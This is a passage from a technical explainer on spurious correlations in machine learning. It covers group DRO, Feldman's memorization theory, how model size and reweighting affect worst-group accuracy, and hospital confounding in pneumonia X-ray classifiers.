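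Equal sampling came close to group DRO on the image datasets but did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group. Tuning relied on validation data with group labels, and on Waterbirds the validation set was balanced between backgrounds. The researchers warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

The groups don't have to be defined perfectly. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Group DRO with the strong penalty still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups.

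### Why small groups have larger gaps

A model can fit a small group through coincidences that would cancel out in a larger one. Suppose 1,000 rules each guess a two-way label at random, and training picks the rule with the best score. The best rule will typically be right about 72% of the time on 56 training examples and about 53% of the time on 3,498. On new examples, the rule picked in either case is right half the time, so accuracy drops by about 22 points for the small group and 3 for the large one.

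The gap in this example shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group, and grows with the number of rules to choose from. Sagawa and colleagues use an estimate of the same form, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where the constant $C$ represents the model's capacity to fit coincidences. By this estimate, the gap is $\sqrt{3498/56} \approx 7.9$ times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

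In the group DRO model with the strong penalty, the measured gap in accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The smallest group has the larger gap, as the formula predicts, but the ratio between the two gaps is about twice the predicted ratio. This isn't a close test of the formula, because the formula estimates a gap in loss rather than accuracy, and two groups are too few to establish how the gap depends on group size.

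Group size alone doesn't determine the gap. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, about 25 times the number of waterbirds on land, so with the same $C$ the gap for blond men should be a fifth as large. Under ERM with standard settings, it was larger, at 59 points compared with 40 for waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues add the estimate to each group's loss before group DRO picks the worst one:

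$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on the Waterbirds validation data, the correction is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The two groups' corrected losses are therefore equal when the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. The same correction would not change what a model learns under ERM, because it would add the same constant to the average loss whatever the parameters.

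The correction raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the correction was too strong, improving accuracy on the small groups but reducing it on the large ones.

Giving more weight to a tiny group can also make a model do worse on new examples. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) simulated three groups with 499, 499 and 2 training examples. The best boundary for the middle group was also the best compromise for all three. Group DRO split its weight between the two outer groups, one of which had only two examples. The paper's method favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss across groups, so it trained mostly on the middle group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.59, compared with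 0.77 for group DRO.

In another simulation, Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in one of the two large groups. The model was too simple to fit the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed high and group DRO trained on it almost exclusively. Group DRO is therefore vulnerable to label noise even when it has group labels.

### Feldman's argument for memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many natural datasets a model can come close to the lowest possible error only if it fits examples that the rest of the data can't explain.

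In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution is "long-tailed". Some will have only one example in the training set, called a singleton. In the simplest version of the argument, a model can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has been trained on an example from that subpopulation.

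Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and two kinds of rare subpopulation. There are 1,000 "atypical" subpopulations, each making up one in 10,000 of the data, and 10,000 "outliers", each making up one in a million. On average, the training set will contain exactly one example from each of 368 atypical subpopulations and 99 outliers. Learning the labels of those atypical examples makes the model right on another 3.7% of new data, while learning the outlier labels adds only 0.01%. But a single example doesn't show which kind of subpopulation it came from. The best strategy is to fit all of these examples, including the nearly useless outliers, because a model that fits none of them loses the 3.7%.

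Feldman proves a general version of this. For a learning algorithm $A$,

$$\text{error}(A) \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[\text{singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a random subpopulation and $n$ is the number of training examples. $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, it is about $0.79/n$. If all rare subpopulations were outliers, it would be only $0.01/n$, and ignoring singletons would add almost no error.

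Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds at least $0.47/n$ to its error. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten wrong. This raises its error by about $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

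The argument extends to some mislabelled examples. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the model should fit it, even though some such labels will be wrong. But if a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the model can learn the right label from those, and fitting the wrong one can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says that memorization may reduce accuracy when label noise is high, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets.

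For continuous data such as photographs, Feldman's theory also assumes coupling, which means that the model's prediction for a training example influences its predictions for new examples from the same subpopulation. If a model recognizes only the exact photograph it was trained on, fitting that photograph doesn't improve its predictions for new ones.

### Testing the argument by removing examples

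To test this, researchers need a measure of memorization. Feldman defines the memorization of example $i$ as the difference that the example makes to its own prediction:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\,h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i\,] - \Pr[\,h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i\,]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, and $h$ is the trained model. The average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. By the same reasoning, the average score within a group is roughly that group's gap. If waterbirds on land were the worst group in the standard ERM run, their average score was about 0.4, compared with 0.03 for the whole training set.

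The training score doesn't depend on how the model fits an example. A network trained on only one image of a pelican from below might learn the outline of its wings, which other pelicans share, or the arrangement of clouds behind it. Either would produce a high score on that image, but only the outline would help the network recognize other pelicans.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, because removing one example at a time and retraining would take millions of runs. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This gave them a memorization score for each training example and an estimate of its influence on each test example.

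On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples. The memorized examples probably matter more than this small difference suggests, because removing a random third of the data also removes about a third of them.

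A more direct test used CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training example raised accuracy on a test example of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test examples, and 774 of those depended on a single training example. They then removed the training examples in these pairs and retrained:

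| CIFAR-100 test accuracy | All training data | Without the influential examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced test examples | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 examples account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. That fits the theory well, since each removed example mattered mostly for a few similar images.

Some of the effect comes from how the datasets were assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar objects in separate photographs. The researchers found only 35 pairs on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

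The experiment only compares training with an example to training without it, so it leaves open whether a network could have learned more from the example by fitting it differently. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### When memorization replaces the core feature

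*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes data on which memorization does harm. Each input contains a core feature that reliably indicates the label, an attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many noise entries unique to that example. The attribute is scaled up so that the model learns it faster.

When the simulation had no noise entries, ERM learned the attribute first and classified the majority correctly. The minority's loss stayed high until the model learned the core feature, after which it did well on new examples from both groups. When the noise entries were included, the model used them to fit the minority examples instead. The training loss reached zero, which left no error to drive learning of the core feature, and the model failed on new minority examples.

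Suppose a network labels an image "waterbird" when its score is positive. For one training image of a waterbird on land, the background contributes −3 to the score and the image's quirks contribute +5, so the total is +2 and the network classifies it correctly. A new image of a waterbird on land has the same kind of background but different quirks, which contribute about zero on average, so its score is about −3 and the network gets it wrong.

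Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with a very weak penalty, in the limit of a large training set. The model classifies the training data perfectly with or without noise entries. Without them, its accuracy on new examples also tends to 100%. With enough noise entries and a strong enough attribute, it labels every new example by the attribute, so its accuracy on the minority tends to zero. Real networks usually fail less severely. The network trained with ERM classified 60.0% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, so it had learned something about birds as well as backgrounds.

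On Waterbirds, the researchers estimated memorization scores with an approximation that avoids retraining, and found higher scores in the minority groups. They then trained a network with their own method, which uses predictions for each example from models that were not trained on it. If such a model gives a waterbird on land only a 5% chance of being a waterbird, the method puts the correct label at a disadvantage of $\ln 19$, or 2.94, in the network's scores. The network needs other evidence to overcome this disadvantage, which encourages it to learn the bird's shape.

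With this method, memorization scores were lower overall and similar across groups. Worst-group test accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. Average accuracy fell by 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. But the method also gives the minority more influence on training, so the gains in worst-group accuracy may not be due to less memorization.

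Experiments that remove individual neurons come closer to a causal test. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with ERM. For each of 100 training images of blond men and 100 from other groups, they searched for the fewest neurons whose removal would flip the model's prediction on that image without disturbing its predictions on a random batch. Flipping the prediction required removing far fewer neurons for blond men than for the other groups. Removing the neurons found for a single blond man improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

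They then trained a network in which some neurons in one layer respond to every example, while each of the others is available only to a random subset of the training examples. With all neurons active, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45%. With the example-specific neurons switched off, it reached about 80%. This is fairly strong evidence that fitting individual examples can mask a more useful rule that the network has also learned. Part of the gain could come from a general shift towards predicting "blond", and a network without this layer may not separate the general rule from the fitting of individual examples so cleanly.

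*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that, on Waterbirds, removing at most three neurons changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in a minority group but by no more than about 2 in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that those neurons helped the network fit particular training images. But even before the removal, the network had fitted only 47.8% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two minority groups, so the result is weak evidence about networks that fit every training example.

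### Rare examples with and without a shared rule

The most important difference between these cases is whether the model could have learned the right label from the rest of the training data. In Feldman's theoretical model, nothing else predicts a singleton's label, so a learner can only fit the example or guess. Waterbirds on land have the same core feature, their shape, as the 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, so a model that has learned those shapes can recognize a waterbird on land without having seen one.

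Bayat and colleagues accept this distinction and count the memorization in Feldman's theory as "good". They illustrate it with a regression model that has to fit noisy measurements of a smooth curve. When the example-specific inputs are weak, the model learns the curve and uses those inputs only to absorb the leftover noise, which does little harm to its predictions on new data. When the inputs are ten times as strong, the model uses them instead of learning part of the curve. Without these inputs, the model has to bend the curve through every noisy point, and its predictions between the points become very poor.

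Both kinds of rare example can occur in the same group. The waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset range from pelicans to puffins, and a species that appears only once on land may also look unlike the others. The network may then need that photograph to learn what the species looks like, but it would do better to ignore the trees in the background.

An ordinary duck on an unusual background may have as high a memorization score as an unusual duck, so the score can't separate the two kinds of example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports the same problem for common measures of an example's difficulty, which mostly track the spurious attribute. It therefore trains one network to learn the spurious attribute and another to learn the core feature, and computes a proxy for the memorization score from each.

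The distinction also affects whether developers should try to limit memorization. Feldman and Zhang warn that techniques that limit it, such as model compression, will harm under-represented subpopulations the most. Consistent with that warning, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty. Yet group DRO reached 84.6% with the same penalty. The penalty made it harder to fit the exceptions one by one, and only group DRO's training objective strongly favored getting them right in another way.

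## How model size affects reliance on a spurious attribute

Like a strong penalty, a smaller network limits memorization, so it might also help protect the rare group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training models of many sizes with the reweighted objective, which counts every group equally. The largest models had the lowest average error and some of the highest error on the rare group.

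### Model size under reweighting

The CelebA experiments used a ten-layer residual network and varied the width of its layers from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments used a simpler model whose size is easy to control. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into a list of numbers, and logistic regression with no regularization penalty then classified the images using up to 10,000 random combinations of those numbers.

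| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| | large enough to fit every training example | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| | large enough to fit every training example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would pick a model that does badly on blond men or waterbirds on land.

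Under ERM, which does not reweight groups, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. ERM's lowest average errors, 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, came from very large models. A small model therefore helped only when the training objective gave the rare group more weight.

A strong penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, in line with the 2019 experiments on group DRO. Even with that penalty, a small network still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, while larger models did better on Waterbirds over the range of sizes tested.

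### Counting the examples to memorize

Sagawa and colleagues propose that, among all the models that fit the training data, training favours those that memorize the fewest examples. They use this to explain why a large model does not learn the same rule as a small one and memorize only the training examples that the rule gets wrong. A large model that did this would also fit all the training data, and it would still do well on new examples from the rare group.

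Suppose a training set has 950 majority and 50 minority examples. The attribute gives the right label for the whole majority and the wrong one for the whole minority. The core feature is noisy and gives the wrong label for 20% of each group. A model that uses the core feature has to memorize 200 examples, while a model that uses the attribute has to memorize only 50. If we discard majority examples until 50 remain, the comparison reverses:

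| Training set | To memorize when using the core feature | To memorize when using the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 200 | 50 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | 20 | 50 |

Using the spurious attribute takes less memorization than using the core feature whenever the minority's share of the data is smaller than the core feature's error rate. If sharper photographs cut that error rate to 1%, a model that uses the core feature would have to memorize only 10 of the 1,000 examples, fewer than if it used the spurious attribute.

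Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 3,000 examples and a 10% minority. They encoded the core feature and the attribute in 100 noisy numbers each. The core feature's numbers were so noisy that even the best rule using them alone would misclassify about 16% of examples. Relying on the attribute would misclassify fewer, roughly the 10% in the minority. Under reweighting, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data. Very large models levelled off at about 55%.

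In the simulation, a large model had the lowest worst-group error when the attribute was replaced with noise, and also when the groups were made equal in size. Small models had an advantage only when the attribute was at least as informative as the core feature. This is strong evidence that large models fail in the simulation because of the attribute and the imbalance, not simply because they are large. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where groups differ in more than one attribute and the core feature is usually harder to extract.

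### From counting to the smallest weights

The max-margin classifier limits memorization because it has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and memorizing an example makes the weights larger. Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model whose input contains one number for the core feature, one for the spurious attribute and many noise entries. With enough noise entries, the noise in any two examples is nearly perpendicular. The model can then memorize a training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to the weights, which corrects the example's score with almost no effect on any other example.

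We can calculate the cost exactly if the noise vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Raising one example's margin by $k$ then adds $k^2$ to the sum of the squared weights. If $m_i$ is the margin that the core feature and the attribute give example $i$ without any memorization, finding the max-margin classifier comes down to

$$\min_{w_c,\,w_a}\; w_c^2 + w_a^2 + \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - m_i)^2$$

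The last term is the penalty for memorization. In the 1,000 examples above, suppose both features equal $1$ or $-1$. A model with a weight of 1 on the attribute and 0 on the core feature has to raise 50 margins from −1 to 1. Each adds a penalty of 4, for a total of 200. If the two weights are swapped, the model has to raise 200 margins, and the total penalty is 800.

The minimum-norm solution uses both features. If the core feature's errors are spread evenly over the groups, the weights are about 0.81 on the attribute and 0.16 on the core feature. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the memorized noise, so the prediction follows the attribute whenever the two features disagree. The model is therefore right on all new majority examples and wrong on all new minority examples. With 50 examples in each group, the weights are 0 on the attribute and 0.59 on the core feature, and accuracy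 is 80% in both groups.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a result of this kind for features with Gaussian noise. It requires all of the following:

- There are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and at least 100 minority examples.
- The core feature is noisy enough to point to the wrong label at least 16% of the time.
- The attribute has almost no noise.
- The noise entries are not too strong for the size of the majority. Otherwise memorization would be cheap.

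With enough noise entries, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability, which is worse than random guessing. A model without noise entries can't memorize the training examples. Reweighting brings its worst-group error below one quarter when there are exactly 2,000 majority examples per minority example, the core feature has the least noise allowed, the spurious attribute has no noise, and data is unlimited.

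These conditions are much more extreme than those in the usual datasets. Waterbirds has 19 majority examples per minority example, and the simulation had nine. The theorem shows that model size alone can turn a reasonable worst-group error into a terrible one, but it doesn't show where this starts.

### Why reweighting loses its effect

The cost of memorization above includes no group weights, because reweighting doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Suppose a linear model already separates the training data. Multiplying all its parameters by a large number $k$ leaves every prediction the same but makes the loss smaller. For an example with weight $v$ and margin $m$, the logistic loss is then approximately

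$$v\,e^{-km} = e^{-(km - \ln v)}$$

Giving an example a weight of $v$ is equivalent to subtracting $\ln v$ from its scaled margin $km$. In Waterbirds, reweighting gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is 4.1. Subtracting 4.1 makes a large difference to a scaled margin of 5 but a negligible one to a scaled margin of 1,000. As $k$ grows, the smallest margin determines the loss regardless of the weights, so ERM and reweighting approach the same classifier.

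This equivalence holds for logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks to zero, and for gradient descent that runs forever. Real training stops earlier, when the weights can still affect the result. For neural networks the argument is an analogy, but it fits the CelebA results.

Reweighting doesn't stop working all at once as models grow. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the range in between, where a model has fewer parameters than training examples but not many fewer. This is common when developers retrain only the last layer of a network on a small dataset. The analysis balances two classes instead of groups, and assumes Gaussian data, squared loss and a large number of both examples and parameters. If $d$ is the number of parameters, the weight on the minority class that makes the two error rates equal can be rearranged as

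$$\rho = \frac{n_{\text{maj}} - d/2}{n_{\min} - d/2}$$

The usual weight is the ratio of the class sizes. The correct weight is the same ratio after removing $d/2$ examples from each class, which matters much more for the smaller class. For 800 majority and 200 minority examples, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Weight needed on the minority class |
|---|---|
| very few | 4 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 200 | 7 |
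| 300 | 13 |
| 380 | 61 |
| 400 or more | no finite weight is enough |

Once the model has at least twice as many parameters as minority examples, no finite weight on the minority class can make the two error rates equal, even if the model has far fewer parameters than total training examples. Stromberg and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a network that classifies CelebA faces by whether the hair is straight. As the theory predicts, the best weight on the minority class was larger when there were fewer training examples for the same number of parameters.

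### Discarding most of the data

Reweighting leaves the number of majority examples unchanged, whereas subsampling reduces it and so lowers the cost of using the core feature. For CelebA, it keeps 1,387 images from each of the four groups, or 3.4% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked much better for large networks:

| Training on CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
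|---|---|---|
| ERM, all data, width 96 | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Reweighting, all data, width 1 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling, large network | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With subsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data. These results support the memorization account, because removing majority examples changed the effect of model size in the predicted direction.

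The large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had more than twice the average error of ERM. Sagawa and colleagues therefore describe a tension between using large models and using all the data. Both reduce average error, but the training methods they tested achieved low worst-group error only by giving up one of them.

Discarding data is sometimes worse than weighting it. In the model of Stromberg and colleagues, with 200 parameters, 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and class centres two standard deviations from the midpoint, the best weighting gives an error of 5.5% in each class. Discarding 600 majority examples gives 9.1%, because only 400 examples remain to estimate the 200 parameters.

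### Geometric skew

Relying on the spurious attribute requires memorizing fewer examples only if the core feature gets some training examples wrong. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a model might still rely on the attribute when a rule based on the core feature is perfectly accurate but needs larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues describe such a case.

In their four-point dataset, the max-margin classifier ignores the attribute because the core feature is equally clear in every example. In real data, its clarity varies. Nagarajan and colleagues trained max-margin classifiers on handwritten digits without any spurious attribute and found that the weights grew with the number of training examples. They found the same on CIFAR-10. They suspect, but don't prove, that this happens because larger samples include rarer and more difficult examples.

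The majority tends to need larger weights than the minority just because it has more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference geometric skew. The model can use the attribute to help classify the majority, so it needs to rely less on the core feature.

Suppose the core entry always has the right sign but varies in size. It is 0.2 for the hardest majority example and 0.5 for the hardest minority example. The attribute is $1$ or $-1$.

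| Classifier | Core weight | Attribute weight | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights that use only the core feature | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Max-margin | 2.86 | 0.43 | 8.3 |

The core-only and max-margin classifiers both label every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1. On a new minority example with a core entry of 0.1, the core-only classifier is correct with a margin of 0.5, but the max-margin classifier is wrong, with a margin of $0.29 - 0.43 = -0.14$. The max-margin classifier would label a majority example with the same core entry correctly.

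Let $r$ be the size of the smallest core-only weights that fit the minority, divided by the size of the smallest core-only weights that fit everyone. For a task that meets their conditions, with an attribute of $1$ or $-1$, Nagarajan and colleagues bound the max-margin classifier's weight on the attribute:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The upper bound comes from the minority examples. An attribute weight of $w_a$ lowers each of their margins by $w_a$, so the core feature has to supply a margin of $1 + w_a$ on them. This takes core weights at least $1 + w_a$ times as large as the smallest ones that fit the minority. If these were larger than the core-only weights that fit every example, using the attribute would not make the weights smaller overall.

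As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches zero and the lower bound on the attribute weight approaches 1. At $r = 0.01$, the weight is at least 0.8. With a weight of 1, reversing the attribute on a majority example with a margin of 1 would change its margin to −1. When the two groups need nearly the same weights and $r = 0.9$, the attribute weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose for intermediate values of $r$. In the example above, $r$ is 0.4, so the bounds are −0.26 and 1.5, and the actual weight is 0.43.

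The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain failures in neural networks. In one experiment, they coloured most photographs of cats and dogs bluish and a minority greenish, with no relation between colour and label. When they made all the test images greenish, a residual network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They trace this to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between the two colour channels. A model can therefore fail on a rare group because of an attribute that nobody would identify by looking at the pictures.

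### Larger pretrained networks

In other experiments, larger models did no worse on the worst group, and sometimes did better. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and text networks of different widths and depths on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They used ERM without reweighting and trained until the networks fit all or nearly all training examples.

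| Starting point | Dataset | Effect of a larger network on worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Waterbirds | lower |
| | MultiNLI | lower |
| | CelebA | little change |
| Random weights | all three | little change |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Pham and colleagues recommend large pretrained models when developers don't know the groups, and group DRO when they do.

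These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that increasing model size did harm under reweighting but not under ERM. Pham and colleagues repeated a version of the earlier ERM experiment that varied only the width of the last layer. They also found worst-group errors near 50% for wide models on Waterbirds and on CelebA's blond-hair task.

The benefit of a larger pretrained network may come mostly from better features. Pretraining on a large, varied collection of photographs shows a network many birds against different backgrounds, and a deeper network may extract their shapes more reliably. A network that relies on the core feature would then misclassify fewer training examples, leaving it fewer to memorize than if it relied on the background. The flat results from random starting weights fit this explanation, but Pham and colleagues did not test it directly.

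There is also a theoretical reason to expect little change from extra width under ERM. Even with no explicit penalty, the very wide model that Bombari and Mondelli compare to ridge regression has an implied penalty of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \kappa\,\frac{D}{n}$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in the input, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\kappa$ measures how non-linear the model's activation function is. The formula doesn't include the width, so once the model has many more parameters than training examples, making it wider leaves its reliance on the attribute about the same.

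The activation function matters more than model size. In a simulation with 800 input entries and 2,000 examples, the common S-shaped function tanh gave an implied penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious attribute, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. This analysis holds the first layer fixed, so it doesn't cover networks that learn better features as they grow.

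### Class balance and training time

The effect of size also depends on whether the classes are balanced. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender, race or religion. Balancing the classes requires knowing each example's class label but not its group.

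With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally did better on the worst group. Gains in worst-group accuracy reached 12 percentage points among networks that fit every training example and 40 points among those that didn't. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, larger networks did about the same or worse, with the largest declines on CivilComments.

Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once the networks were large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept rising well past that size. LaBonte and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. They suggest that the spurious attribute in the two image datasets may be less informative relative to the core feature, which is one of the conditions Sagawa and colleagues identified.

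The text networks never fit all of MultiNLI, so a network can have many more parameters than training examples and still not fit every example in practice. On this dataset, larger networks improved worst-group accuracy considerably.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated some of Pham and colleagues' experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, increasing network size helped the worst group much more than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the effect of size for one type of network. A newer type improved with size on CelebA, so the architecture matters too.

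The best balancing method depends on whether the rare groups are in the smaller or larger class. Discarding non-blond people from CelebA until the classes are equal keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Discarding landbirds from Waterbirds until the classes are equal keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water, which hurts that group.

The alternative is to keep all the data and draw the smaller class more often or give it a larger weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, these methods worked well early in training, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. Each of the few blond men appears nearly six times as often as each non-blond person, they say, so a network has many more chances to memorize him. Well-timed early stopping largely prevented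 this. They trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, so the collapse may be milder in ordinary use.

A comparison of model sizes can therefore give different results depending on when training stops. The results for balanced classes are good evidence that larger pretrained networks can help rare groups, but the largest of them had only about 100 million parameters.

### Models with billions of parameters

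Larger models from 2025 still relied on spurious attributes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 kinds of misleading pattern, and even the best models of the time often followed the pattern. Fine-tuning on artificial examples improved their answers on patterns absent from the fine-tuning data but lowered their overall performance. The 15 models differ in training data and design as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

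*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) compares three sizes of the same base model, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each was trained as a reward model to score another model's answers about images. A reward model can take a shortcut by judging the text without using the image. Larger models were more accurate overall, but all three did poorly in the hardest tests on data from a different source.

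The researchers also trained a model of each size with a method that reweights examples during training to discourage the shortcut. On data from different sources, the method raised average accuracy by 6.4 points for the smallest model, 6.8 for the middle one and 10.4 for the largest, so in this experiment it was no less useful for larger models.

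## Evidence from image classifiers

Waterbirds contains a deliberately introduced misleading pattern, so the groups to check are known in advance. Similar patterns occur unintentionally in other datasets. There, the groups often have no labels, and they can differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell why a classifier fails on one of them.

### Recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They held out X-rays from Indiana University as an external test set. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

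The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals hardly changed the network's AUC at either hospital, but on a test set that mixed their images, its AUC was 0.931. Much of that score comes from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches 0.861.

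That rule does so well because about 91% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it come from NIH. So in 73% of all pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and recognizing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Given its AUC within each hospital, the network must have ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.931. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

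This shows that a network could use the hospital as a cue, but not that the pneumonia network did. To test that, the researchers assembled sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the AUC rose on new images from the training hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

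That is strong evidence of confounding. The hospital influences both how the image looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, just as habitat influences both the background of a photo and which bird appears in it.

The simple comparisons between hospitals are weaker evidence. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average than NIH's, and the hospitals' labels came from different software, so a network could do worse at another hospital because of these differences. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the AUC of 0.815 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, so it had learned something about pneumonia too.

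Overfitting and poor learning of rare subgroups may also have contributed. NIH images with pneumonia make up 0.9% of the two hospitals' data, the same share as blond men in CelebA. The AUC alone can't show whether the network fit these images poorly in training or memorized them.

### Groups that the labels leave out

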